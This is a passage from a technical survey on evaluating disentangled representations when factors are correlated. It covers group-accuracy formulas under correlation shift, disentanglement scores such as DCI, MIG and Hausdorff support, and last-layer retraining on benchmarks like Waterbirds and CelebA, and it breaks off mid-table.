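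Funke and colleagues also reduced the number of labels from all 10,260 faces to 5,130, 2,565, 1,026 or 513 for each factor, choosing the faces separately for Male and Smiling. With half the labels, a quarter of the faces have both labels, half have one, and a quarter have none. With 513 labels per factor, only about 26 faces have both labels, and at a training correlation of 0.8 each rare group should contain only one or two of these faces.

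The CMI penalty can still use a face with only one label. For example, shuffling the sex subspaces among smiling people requires smile labels but not sex labels. The MI penalty can use every face because its shuffle requires no labels, yet the CMI penalty still gave clear gains over both alternatives, averaged over three runs. The test images need both labels whichever penalty is used, because the test correlation can't be set without them.

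### Four group accuracies give the whole curve

A group consists of all examples with the same combination of factor values, such as smiling women. Changing the test correlation by resampling changes how many faces come from each group, but it doesn't change what the faces in a group look like. Apart from sampling error, the model's accuracy within each group therefore stays the same. With two evenly split factors, its overall accuracy is

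A(c′) = (1 + c′)/2 · A_common + (1 − c′)/2 · A_rare,

where A_common is the average accuracy on the two groups that were common in training and A_rare is the average on the two that were rare.

This is a straight line in c′, so measurements at any two test correlations determine the rest. A sweep over twenty values can be computed from a table of group accuracies, but it holds less information because it averages the groups in pairs. For example, it can't show whether a model does worse on non-smiling men than on smiling women.

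When the factors are unevenly split, accuracy is still a weighted average of the group accuracies, but the four weights are all different. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 groups, and the pairwise correlations alone no longer determine each group's share of the data, so "accuracy at c′" depends partly on how the experimenter generated the data.

To put the group error rates that Funke and colleagues report for the faces into the formula, we need to know what they count as an error. They seem to count a prediction as wrong if the model gets either sex or smiling wrong, and so puts the face in the wrong group. Their table gives the percentage of "incorrect predictions per subgroup", and they describe the 49% for non-smiling men as a failure to recognise these faces. They also draw one confusion matrix (a table of true against predicted classes) per method, whereas scoring sex and smiling separately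 would normally require two.

The formula works with either way of counting errors, but the choice affects how to read the error rates. If an error means choosing the wrong group, random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time, and a high error rate doesn't show which of the two subspaces caused it.

The following table gives the average error rates within the common and rare groups for models trained at a correlation of 0.8. The last three columns are calculated from the first two.

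| Training objective | Common groups | Rare groups | c′ = 0.8 | c′ = 0 | c′ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss alone | 4.5% | 41% | 8% | 23% | 37% |
| With MI penalty | 26% | 18.5% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| With CMI penalty | 9% | 22% | 10% | 16% | 21% |

The calculation assumes that group error rates don't change with the mix of groups. This can be checked because Funke and colleagues also tested the same models on faces in CelebA's natural proportions. No group's error rate differed by more than five points between the two test sets, and most differed by one point or less.

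By this arithmetic, training with the supervised loss alone gives an error rate 29 points higher at c′ = −0.8 than at 0.8. Adding the CMI penalty reduces the difference to 10 points. This is a big improvement, but Funke and colleagues overstate it when they write that minimising CMI can "largely eliminate" the gap, since about a third of it remains on the faces.

### A single shifted test set can pick the wrong model

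The model with the MI penalty would rank first if the models were tested only at c′ = −0.8, with 19% errors against 21% for the CMI penalty. But at the training correlation it misclassifies a quarter of the faces, three times as many as a model trained with the supervised loss alone. The MI penalty adds errors mostly in the groups that were common in training, which make up only a tenth of the reversed test set. Funke and colleagues make the same observation about their own results.

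A lead of less than two points could disappear with another training run. But it doesn't depend on the particular validation images, because the MI penalty still leads by about one point at c′ = −0.8 when the error rates come from the natural mix.

Comparing the change in accuracy instead of its level doesn't solve the problem. Between c′ = 0.8 and −0.8, the MI model's error changes by 6 points and the CMI model's by 10, so the worse model's accuracy is more stable. The accuracy of a model that guessed at random wouldn't change at all. Good separation should keep accuracy both high and stable, and checking this requires at least two test correlations.

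The CMI model has the lowest error when c′ is between about −0.66 and 0.62. Above that range the supervised loss alone is better, and below it the MI penalty is better. The upper limit is almost the same as the 0.61 in the linear example, probably by coincidence.

Müller and colleagues found a similar result with digits. The main task was to decide whether a digit was small (0 to 4) or large (5 to 9), and line thickness was the correlated factor. They compared ordinary training with three other methods. The first penalises MI between the subspaces, and the second penalises distance correlation, which is also zero only for independent variables. The third trains an adversarial classifier to predict line thickness from the representation, while training the encoder to prevent this.

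| Method | c′ = 0.9 | c′ = 0 | c′ = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss alone | 98.2% | 86.4% | 79.3% |
| Distance correlation penalty | 98.4% | 91.2% | 87.1% |
| Adversarial classifier | 97.6% | 92.5% | 89.7% |
| MI penalty | 93.5% | 91.6% | 94.2% |

A different method comes first in each column. The MI penalty does best on the inverted test but is last at the training correlation, much as it was for the faces. It also needed far more training, because the network that estimates MI had to be updated on many batches for every update of the encoder.

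The straight-line formula implies that accuracy at c′ = 0 should be the average of the accuracies at 0.9 and −0.9, but in every row it is one to two and a half points lower. For the MI penalty it is lower than both, which can't happen if group accuracies are constant. The likely reason is that the images for the first column came from the training collection and those for the other two from a separate test collection. Small differences between columns may therefore have nothing to do with correlation. It is safer to draw all the test sets from one pool of images.

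The formula also applies only to accuracy and other scores that average over individual examples. Medical studies often use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Each comparison involves two patients who may come from different groups, so the AUROC depends on the square of c′ as well as on c′ itself.

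In the chest X-ray experiment of Müller and Berens, ordinary training achieved an AUROC of 79% on the balanced test and 46% on the inverted one. This means that on the inverted test, a patient with fluid around the lungs was slightly more likely to score below a patient without it than above. About 90% of the comparisons in that test are between two patients from rare groups, so the 46% mostly describes how the model ranks those patients.

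The experiment with eye scans shows how a test set can fail to reveal the problem. The condition was drusen, small deposits under the retina, and the second factor was an artificial filter imitating noise from the scanner. The original test set contained no filtered scans, so the filter couldn't affect how they were ranked, and every method scored 98% or 99%. The score for ordinary training fell to 92% when half the scans were filtered and to 74% when the correlation was reversed.

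Müller and Berens didn't include a test at the training correlation, so the MI penalty seems to help everywhere on the X-rays. The earlier study by Müller and colleagues did include one, and there the penalty raised the AUROC on the inverted test from 45.8% to 87.7% but lowered it at the training correlation from 98.5% to 93.8%. That loss would matter to a hospital whose patients resemble the training data.

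A program can even do well on a reversed test without looking at the image. In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) examined VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. For a given type of question, answers common in the training data tend to be rare in the test data. One of their programs reads only the first few words of the question, looks up how often each answer followed them in training, and guesses at random, giving rarer answers higher odds.

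On the yes-or-no questions in the shifted test, this program was right 83% of the time, compared with 43% for an ordinary trained model and 73% for the best published method in the comparison. On questions held out from the training data, the ordinary model did better than the program, scoring 79% to its 55%.

The same trick would work on the faces. A model that recognised only a person's sex, and answered "smiling" for every woman and "not smiling" for every man, would classify about 90% of the faces correctly at c′ = −0.8 and about 10% at c′ = 0.8.

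Researchers working on VQA-CP usually checked their methods on unshifted data, but only after retraining the model on a more balanced dataset. Inverting the odds does little harm on that dataset, so the weakness was almost invisible. Random guesses scored 64% on yes-or-no questions with inverted odds and 66% without. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both shifted and unshifted data.

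### What a report of the test should include

The most useful figures are the accuracies on the four groups, with the number of test images in each. A reader can use them to calculate the accuracy at any c′, but can't recover them from the accuracy at only one or two values of c′. Papers should report these accuracies for each factor separately and for both together, so that readers can tell whether the model got the smile or the sex wrong.

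A test set with equal groups is best for measuring the error rate of each group. Among 1,000 faces with a correlation of 0.8 between being male and smiling, only 50 are non-smiling men, so an error rate of 25% for that group would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. With 250 faces in each group, the standard error would be below 3 points.

Some summary figures are worth reporting even though they can be calculated from the group accuracies. Accuracy at the training correlation shows how much the separation reduces performance there, accuracy at c′ = 0 shows performance when the correlation is no help, and accuracy under a reversed correlation shows how low performance can fall. For the faces, nobody who saw those three figures together would have chosen the MI model for its 19%. The worst group's accuracy is also worth reporting, because even the CMI model gets a quarter of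 the non-smiling men wrong.

Readers also need the training correlation, the number of training images per group and the reference model's accuracy. Without that accuracy, they can't distinguish a model that relies on the correlation from one that does poorly on blurred or partly covered images.

Finally, the experimenter should train each model several times and report the spread. In the eye-scan experiment, Müller and Berens trained each method on five splits of the data. On the inverted test, the standard deviation of the AUROC was 15 points for ordinary training and below half a point for distance correlation with rebalanced training data. A single run would have given a fair estimate for the second method but a very poor one for ordinary training.

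## Other measures of disentanglement for correlated factors

Accuracy on shifted data measures disentanglement only indirectly, because it also depends on how the readout uses the representation. Several researchers have looked for scores that directly measure how well a representation separates the factors and that still work when the factors are correlated. These scores don't always agree with one another or with accuracy on shifted data.

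### One correlated pair among fifteen

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 variational autoencoders (VAEs), each of which compresses an image into ten numbers and learns to rebuild the image from them. Of these, 2,880 learned from images alone, and the rest also had pairs of images that differed in a single factor. The images came from three collections with independent factors: flat shapes (dSprites), a coloured object in a room (Shapes3D) and a robot arm (MPI3D).

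To make two factors s₁ and s₂ correlated, the experimenters drew training images with probability

p(s₁, s₂) ∝ exp(−(s₁ − αs₂)² / 2σ²),

where α puts both factors on the same scale. The smaller σ is, the more closely the factors agree. Träuble and colleagues used values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 (as a fraction of the factors' range), which work out at correlations of roughly 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. All the other factors stayed independent.

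They then measured how entangled each pair of factors was. They used a classifier built from decision trees to predict each factor from the ten numbers and to find how important each number was for each factor. Two factors count as linked if they depend on the same numbers, and the pair's entanglement score is the importance threshold at which the link breaks. A high score means the factors are hard to separate.

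| Dataset and correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Typical other pair, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| dSprites, orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D, two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The effect is large on Shapes3D and is also clear when object colour is one of the correlated factors. On the other two datasets, the scores move in the same direction but only by a few hundredths.

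VAEs tend to mix correlated factors because they treat their latent variables as independent. If size and angle rise together in the training data, a VAE with one variable for each would generate large objects at small angles far more often than they appear in that data. Träuble and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness assumptions, a VAE can match the distribution of correlated training data exactly only if its latent variables mix the factors. On Shapes3D, one variable typically followed size and angle as they rose together, and another followed the difference between them.

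The standard scores for the whole representation, including MIG and DCI, showed no clear trend as the correlation grew stronger, whether or not the factors were also correlated in the test images. Shapes3D has six factors, and only one of their fifteen pairs was correlated. A score that averages over all the factors changes little when a model fails to separate one pair, and differences in how well the models separate the other factors can easily hide the change.

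Träuble and colleagues therefore recomputed the scores for the two correlated factors alone. DCI now reflected the entanglement, but the other scores still showed a weak trend or none.

### Standard scores on uncorrelated data

The simplest remedy, mentioned earlier, is to compute the standard scores on data in which the factors are independent. Any information about sex in the smile subspace is then a leak. In the example of foot length and height, with noise of variance 0.1, if the two factors were independent, height would account for 3% of the variance of the foot-length number with the supervised loss alone, 14% with MI forced to zero, and none with CMI forced to zero.

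Funke and colleagues did this for the faces, with five models per training objective and a training correlation of 0.8. The separated attribute predictability (SAP) score in the table resembles MIG but compares prediction errors rather than mutual information. IRS is the interventional robustness score.

| Score on uncorrelated faces | Supervised loss alone | With MI penalty | With CMI penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
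| DCI disentanglement | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| MIG | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| SAP | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| IRS | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The CMI penalty scores highest by a clear margin on DCI, MIG and SAP, as it does on accuracy at c′ = 0. The MI penalty scores much better than the supervised loss alone on DCI but slightly worse on MIG and SAP, though the latter differences are well within the spread between runs. These two objectives have almost the same accuracy at c′ = 0. IRS hardly separates the three objectives, since its uncertainty is about 0.04 for each.

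This agreement is encouraging, but the scores come from models with two numbers, one per factor, and the accuracies from models with ten, so nobody has compared the two kinds of measure on the same face models. The DCI disentanglement score also does not measure how well the representation predicts the factors. A number that carries only a little information about smiling, and none about sex, has a perfect disentanglement score. This may be why the MI penalty scores well on DCI disentanglement even though it more than tripled the errors at the training correlation. Anyone who reports the disentanglement score should also report DCI's informativeness score.

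Funke and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt these measures. On artificial data with yes-or-no factors, they found that models with the MI penalty did not keep their accuracy when the correlation changed. Yet on such data with ten factors, the MI penalty reached a DCI score of 0.98 and a MIG of 0.94, compared with 0.41 and 0.18 for the supervised loss alone. The encoder they already knew to be best scored only slightly higher, at 1.00 and 0.98, so judging by these scores alone, there would seem to be little reason to use the CMI penalty.

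All ten factors were correlated with one another in that experiment, and the face models had only two factors, so neither average included unaffected pairs that could hide the effect of the correlation. This probably explains why Funke and colleagues saw large differences in overall scores on uncorrelated data and Träuble and colleagues did not. With many factors, it is safer to compute the scores on the correlated factors alone as well as on uncorrelated data.

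### Every combination possible, if not equally likely

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, replace independence with a weaker requirement. The support of a distribution is the set of values that can occur at all. It is factorised if every value of one number can occur together with every value of the others:

S(z₁, …, z_k) = S(z₁) × … × S(z_k).

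Independent numbers always meet this requirement, but correlated numbers can meet it too. Cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can stand on sand. The 1,000 faces also meet the requirement, because 50 of the men don't smile and 50 of the women do. A representation can therefore have factorised support and still keep the information that smiling and sex share, which is lost when training forces the subspaces to be independent.

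To measure how far a representation is from this ideal, Roth and colleagues take two of its numbers and form every combination of the values found in a batch of images. They then measure the distance from each combination to the nearest pair of values that an image in the batch has. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance for those two numbers, and they add up the Hausdorff distances for all pairs of numbers.

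Suppose two factors each run from 0 to 1 and all combinations occur, though most lie near the diagonal. If z₁ and z₂ equal the factors, the possible points fill a square and the distance is zero. If instead z₁ is the sum of the factors and z₂ the difference, the points fill a diamond. The highest sum, 2, never occurs together with the highest difference, 1, and the nearest possible point is 0.71 away. The distance doesn't depend on the strength of the correlation or on the labels.

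In practice, rare combinations may be missing from a batch. With 64 images and a correlation of 0.8, about one batch in 27 would contain no non-smiling men. The strongest correlation that Roth and colleagues applied to pairs of factors has σ = 0.1, which is a correlation of about 0.94. At this setting, the opposite extremes are e⁵⁰ times less likely than combinations on the diagonal, so no dataset would contain them. The support is then factorised only in theory, and even a representation that separates the factors perfectly would have a positive distance.

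Roth and colleagues used the distance mainly as a training penalty. They added it to the loss of a β-VAE, a VAE whose loss pushes its numbers more strongly towards independence. The table gives the median DCI disentanglement scores on uncorrelated Shapes3D images, out of 100.

| Correlation in the training data | β-VAE | β-VAE with support penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 91 |
| One pair of factors | 72 | 81 |
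| Two pairs | 56 | 68 |
| Three pairs | 37 | 48 |
| One factor correlated with all the others | 38 | 64 |

The β-VAE's score is no lower with one correlated pair than with none, much as Träuble and colleagues would predict, but this depends on the data. Another pair on Shapes3D lowered the median to 65, and a single correlated pair on dSprites lowered it from 32 to 10. The support penalty helped in every row of the table, but the representation was often still poor. On MPI3D with three correlated pairs, the best median for any method was 14.

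In the same study, Roth and colleagues also tested transfer across correlation shifts. They trained encoders on Shapes3D at several correlation strengths, applied each to test data at several others, and predicted the factors with decision trees. The β-VAE's accuracy fell as the training correlation grew and as the test data became more varied. Adding the support penalty made little difference for small shifts but improved accuracy by up to 28% for the largest.

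This is close to the test that Funke and colleagues propose, except that they train the readout together with the encoder at the training correlation c, while the decision trees here are trained on representations of data at the test correlation. Relying on the old correlation would not help a readout trained at the new one. The accuracy therefore shows whether the encoder preserved the information about each factor, but not whether a classifier trained before the shift would have stayed accurate.

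The benefit of the support penalty also depended on how many labels the trees were trained on. Without correlation, the relative improvement rose from 4% to 45% as labels became scarcer. It reached nearly 80% when the trees could use only the single most informative number for each factor. A tree with all ten numbers and plenty of labels can undo much of the mixing, so its accuracy is a weaker measure of how well the encoder separated the factors.

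The distance can also be used as a score by itself. Its value on the training data went down as DCI on the test data went up, although the relationship was weaker when the training correlation was strong. Because it requires no labels, it could help compare models during development, when a labelled test set with a different correlation may not exist yet.

### Minimality and sufficiency

Almudévar and Ortega keep mutual information but change what they divide it by. For a number z in the representation, a factor s and the image x, they define

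minimality = I(z; s) / I(z; x) and sufficiency = I(s; z) / I(s; x).

Minimality is the share of the information in z that is about the factor. Sufficiency is the share of the available information about the factor that z contains. Both run from 0 to 1. To compute minimality for a whole representation, one matches each number with the factor that gives it the highest minimality and averages over the numbers. For sufficiency, one matches each factor with the number that gives it the highest sufficiency and averages over the factors.

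If a smile number holds only the smile label, its minimality and sufficiency are both 1 at any correlation, whereas MIG changes with the correlation. If the number also holds a copy of the person's sex, its sufficiency is still 1 but its minimality falls. In the 1,000 faces, smile and sex together contain 1.47 bits and smile alone contains 1 bit, so the minimality is 1/1.47 = 0.68.

For uncorrelated faces, the same leaky number would have a minimality of 0.5. Almudévar and Ortega want the score to rise with the correlation, arguing that a copy of sex is largely information about smiling when the two nearly always agree. This is a drawback for someone worried about correlation shift.

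| Correlation in the evaluation data | Minimality of a smile number with a copy of sex | CMI with sex, given smiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.47 bits |
| 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.08 bits |

The encoder is identical in all three rows. At a correlation of 0.98, the leak almost disappears from both measures, yet a readout that used the copy of sex instead of the smile would be right only half the time on uncorrelated faces. So even measures that allow for correlation are best computed on uncorrelated data. Otherwise, they describe the representation only for the population in the evaluation data.

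Almudévar and Ortega's condition for keeping factors apart compares each subspace with the other factors, while the one Funke and colleagues use compares the subspaces with each other. The two conditions are equivalent if each subspace equals its own factor exactly, but they can differ otherwise.

If the sex subspace is empty and the smile subspace holds a copy of the sex factor, the conditional mutual information (CMI) between the subspaces is zero, but the smile subspace still has information about sex beyond what the smile implies. Only Almudévar and Ortega's condition detects this extra information, though the supervised loss normally prevents empty subspaces.

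In the other case, the stretched tape measure makes the CMI between the subspaces positive even for an encoder that keeps the measurements separate. Almudévar and Ortega's condition still holds, because among people with equally long feet the foot-length number varies only with the tape's error, which is unrelated to their true height. Comparing a subspace with the labels seems better for measuring correlation leaks, although comparing subspaces with each other allows training on images that have only one label.

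Minimality is stricter than either condition because it requires the number to contain nothing except its factor. Measurement error, lighting and background all lower it. In the foot-length example, even the separated encoder would score below 1, although its accuracy doesn't change with the correlation. Low minimality can therefore mean leakage from another factor or ordinary noise.

### Interventions and a test on 36 encoders

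The interventional robustness score comes from a causal view of disentanglement. As Almudévar and Ortega describe it, a number has a perfect score if it changes when someone changes its own factor but not when they change any other. Changing one factor while holding the rest fixed removes any correlation the factors had in the data. This is easy with computer-generated rooms, where the experimenter can enlarge an object without changing anything else. Nobody can change only the sex of a person in a photograph, so for faces the score has to come from comparing different people.

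Almudévar and Ortega used this score to check their own measures on neural networks. They trained 36 encoders on each of dSprites, MPI3D and Shapes3D, one for each combination of six network designs and six training methods. They then introduced dependence between one, two or three pairs of factors, or between one factor and all the others, and ranked the encoders by each measure.

Minimality agreed well with the interventional robustness score on every dataset and at every level of dependence. Most other measures agreed weakly with that score or ranked the encoders in the opposite order. Sufficiency best predicted the accuracy of a classifier that had 1,000 training examples and could use only one number per factor. It remained the best predictor as the factors became more dependent, while the other measures became much less reliable.

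The result for sufficiency is unsurprising. Sufficiency is the information about a factor in the best single number, and the accuracy depends on how well a classifier can predict the factor from a single number, so the two should agree. More importantly, the experiment can't show whether minimality or sufficiency predicts accuracy under correlation shift, because it varies how dependent the factors are but doesn't train a classifier at one correlation and test it at another. With only 36 encoders, a rank correlation has a standard error of up to about 0.17, so small differences between measures mean little.

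Estimating the information is also difficult. Almudévar and Ortega sort the values of each number into bins, usually 20, and count them. In their tests, the choice of bins changed the size of the scores but hardly changed how well they agreed with accuracy or robustness. Binning becomes a problem for larger subspaces. Funke and colleagues used five numbers for smiling and five for sex, and 20 bins for each of five numbers make 3.2 million cells, far more than their 10,260 training images could fill. Almudévar and Ortega acknowledge this limit and suggest other estimators for such cases. Binning also makes the scores unsuitable as a training objective, because a small change to the encoder usually leaves every value in the same bin.

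Their calculation also sets I(s; x) equal to the factor's full entropy, which assumes that the image always reveals the factor. This is false for partly covered digits, so even the best possible encoder would have a sufficiency below 1, just as its accuracy would be below 100%.

### What recent papers report

New methods are still evaluated with scores that assume independent factors. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a network that turns random noise into the compressed code of an image in many small steps. They divide each step into parts, one per factor, and penalise parts that point in similar directions. Their main comparison with earlier methods uses the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement on Cars3D, Shapes3D and a version of MPI3D, all of which have independent factors.

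Chi and colleagues argue correctly that the numbers in a representation can be statistically independent and still mix factors, which is a good reason to test new methods on correlated data too. Their penalty compares the parts of a single image's representation and doesn't require independence across the dataset, so it might not fail in the way the MI penalty does, but scores on data with independent factors don't show whether it would.

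Other recent work does change the correlation, including two 2026 papers mentioned earlier: Müller and Berens's on medical images and the one on hidden correlations. These papers are too few to show what is usual, but some of the difference may arise because the papers that change the correlation study classifiers that might rely on the wrong cue, while Chi and colleagues mainly want to generate and edit images.

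### When a score and an accuracy disagree

A direct score can detect a leak that has no effect on accuracy. Suppose the smile subspace holds the smile and a copy of sex, and the linear readout gives the copy a weight of zero. Accuracy is then the same at every c′, but on uncorrelated faces the subspace contains one bit of information about sex. This is harmless if the readout never changes, but it matters if someone later trains a new readout on the subspace, or if the aim was to remove sex from the representation.

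A model that mixes two factors can still handle new combinations of them. Träuble and colleagues tested a Shapes3D model that had clearly mixed object size and viewing angle on images whose combinations of the two had almost no chance of appearing in training. The model reconstructed the images correctly, and their values in the two mixed latent dimensions followed the pattern of the training images. In many models, a linear regression on 100 labelled images was enough to separate the factors, lowering the average entanglement score for the pair from 0.38 to 0.17.

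Such a model is entangled according to DCI, but a readout with access to both numbers might predict size accurately at any correlation. Träuble and colleagues judged the rebuilt images by eye and chose the model for its high DCI score, so their example shows what is possible rather than typical. It also shows that accuracy under correlation shift measures separation only if each readout is confined to its own subspace, as in Funke and colleagues' experiments.

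Both approaches need labels, except for the support distance. Direct scores usually also need an estimator, and the size of a difference in scores is hard to interpret. For example, a hospital can't use an increase in DCI from 0.60 to 0.81 to work out how many more patients its model will classify correctly. Accuracy measures this directly, but the result changes with the readout and with c′.

Accuracy within each group is the more useful measure for a classifier that won't change. When other people will build on an encoder, a direct score on uncorrelated data is at least as important, because nobody knows yet which readouts they will train. One labelled test set with equal numbers in each group is enough for both measures.

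It is unclear how often accuracy under shift and the direct scores would rank models differently. Funke and colleagues compare only three training objectives, and Roth and colleagues train their classifiers on data with the test correlation. A better test would be to take a large collection of models like that of Träuble and colleagues, train a readout for each factor on data with the training correlation, and compare the readouts' accuracy under shift with the direct scores for the correlated pair.

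## Telling a poor representation from a poor classifier

Accuracy depends on both the representation and the readout, so either could cause a drop under correlation shift. For example, the encoder may keep two factors separate and the readout then mix them.

The foot length and height example shows how easily this happens. If the encoder passes on each measurement unchanged, then z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂, and the representation is perfectly disentangled. A regression trained at c = 0.8 to predict foot length from both numbers still gets the same weights as before, 0.81 and 0.14, and the variance explained again falls from 91.9% to 87.6% at c′ = 0. The two models make identical predictions for everyone, so no accuracy figure can distinguish them.

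A classifier can also rely on a misleading attribute for reasons other than measurement noise. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, built artificial data in which each example has one number that follows the label, one that follows a misleading attribute, and many that contain only noise. The label and the attribute agree in 90% of the 1,000 training examples, a correlation of 0.8. Logistic regression relied heavily on the attribute, even though the first two numbers are separate and almost free of noise.

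This happened because the attribute's number was on a scale five times larger. Standard training tends to find the smallest weights that classify the training data correctly, and a number on a larger scale needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. With enough noise numbers, the model could also memorise the 10% of examples where the attribute predicts the wrong label. Holstege and colleagues therefore whitened the representation before training the readout, transforming it so that its dimensions were uncorrelated and every direction had the same variance. Accuracy on test data where the attribute and label were uncorrelated was then almost perfect when there were fewer noise numbers than training examples.

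Whitening doesn't remove the reliance that comes from measurement error. Holstege and colleagues prove that when there are more noise numbers than examples, the weights on the label's number and the attribute's number approach fixed limits. The formulas for these limits match those for a and b in the foot-length example, apart from a difference in scale.

### What one readout per subspace rules out

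A readout can't mix the factors if it receives only its own subspace, as in Funke and colleagues' experiments. In the linear example, the foot-length readout would receive x₁ alone and explain 90.9% of the variance at every c′.

The argument holds for any readout. Suppose the smile subspace contains no information about sex beyond what the smile implies. Then its values have the same distribution for smiling men as for smiling women, so a readout is equally accurate on both groups. The same is true for people who don't smile. Changing the correlation between smiling and sex only changes how many people are in each group, so accuracy stays the same as long as the share of smiling people does. A drop larger than sampling error therefore shows that the subspace contains information about sex beyond what the smile implies.

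That information need not encode the person's sex directly. If beards hide some smiles, the smile subspace will distinguish smiles less clearly in men, and accuracy can change with c′ without any flaw in the encoder. A model trained on uncorrelated data would show much the same change, which is another reason to report its accuracy as a reference.

The size of the drop still depends on how much weight the readout gives to any information about sex in its subspace, and that weight varies with noise, scale and the amount of training data.

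Most research on spurious correlations uses a single classifier that sees the whole representation, so the objection applies to it in full.

### Retraining only the last layer

One way to tell whether the encoder or the readout is responsible is to keep the encoder and replace the readout. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, did this with Waterbirds, where the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds in images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images, a correlation of about 0.87. The smallest of the four bird-background groups has only 56 images.

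They first trained networks on several versions of the data and tested them on birds with and without a background. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group.

| Training images | Tested on birds with backgrounds | Tested on birds on plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
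| Birds on plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Without the background, all the networks recognised the birds about equally well, including the one trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds. The network in the last row was trained on plain grey, so it can't have learned to associate birds with backgrounds, yet its worst-group accuracy was only 75% when backgrounds appeared. A low score in the middle column therefore doesn't prove that a network learned a misleading correlation, since unfamiliar images can evidently reduce accuracy as much.

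Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the last layer of a network trained on the correlated data and kept the other layers fixed. They trained a new last layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. They repeated this on ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights to make the result more stable.

| Task, and the misleading factor | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
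|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA, blond hair (sex) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI, whether two sentences contradict each other (negation words) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments (mentions of social groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they measure accuracy at the training correlation. They drop for the same reason as in the linear example, where the mixed predictor is best at c = 0.8.

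These networks had already been trained on large general collections of images or text, so their representations of birds may have come from that earlier training. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit (0 or 1) in the top half and an image that was harder to classify in the bottom half. When the digit corresponded to the class of the bottom image in 95% or 99% of the training examples, a new readout could classify the bottom image almost as well as a network trained on it alone. At 100%, this still worked for digits and clothing, but not for cars and trucks.

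*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) compares encoders by retraining the last layer of each network. Group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, achieved a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% on Waterbirds, against 68.8% for ordinary training. After last-layer retraining, group DRO achieved 90.0% and ordinary training 91.1%. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after retraining, so the advantage of these methods seems to lie mostly in the last layer. The network's architecture and pretraining mattered more than the training method.

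Retraining changes both the correlation in the readout's data and the images, which the network hasn't seen before. Earlier work found gains even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training data, which suggested that new images alone might help. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this on the four tasks in the table. They first suspected that training maps all the images of a class to nearly the same point, which would distort the original readout, but found no sign of this within the usual training time. Retraining gave no improvement when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, but large improvements when it was better balanced. So most of the gain comes from the change in correlation.

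All of this shows that the information about the bird survives in a form that a linear readout can use, but not that the network represents the bird and the background separately. In the linear example, the entangled encoder computes z₁ = 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ and z₂ = 0.14x₁ + 0.81x₂. A regression trained on both numbers at c′ = 0 would predict foot length as 1.16z₁ − 0.20z₂. This undoes the mixing and explains 90.9% of the variance, so last-layer retraining would give this encoder the best possible score.

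### When the encoder loses information

A new readout can undo mixing only if the encoder has kept enough numbers to do so. In *Freeze then Train* (2023), Ye, Zou and Zhang analyse a linear network that has to compress its input into a few numbers. Its input has a core part, which determines the label apart from some noise of variance η²_core, and a spurious part, which in training equals the label plus noise of variance η²_spu. In the test data the spurious part is only noise. The best predictor for the training data gives the core part a share of

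α = η²_spu / (η²_core + η²_spu)

and the spurious part the remaining 1 − α.

Suppose the encoder can output only one number and the core signal has variance 1. If the noise variance is 0.1 for the core part and 0.4 for the spurious part, α is 0.8 and a retrained readout recovers 98% of the variance of the core signal. If the noise variances are swapped, α is 0.2 and the readout recovers only 38%, because amplifying the weak core signal also amplifies the noise from the spurious part.

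Waterbirds is a favourable case by this account, because the bird always determines the label while the background is wrong 5% of the time. A blurred smile on a face whose sex is obvious would be an unfavourable case. Ye and colleagues varied both kinds of noise in two-part images like those of Kirichenko and colleagues. When the core part was noisier, training made the features worse than the pretrained ones it started from, even after they retrained the last layer. As a remedy, they froze some features learned without labels and trained only the others, which improved accuracy by up to 4.5 points on two common benchmarks when the noise was large.

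In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training data had a coloured patch stuck to the skin nearby, and none of the malignant ones did. They created the missing group for retraining and testing by pasting patches onto malignant images.

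| Group | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
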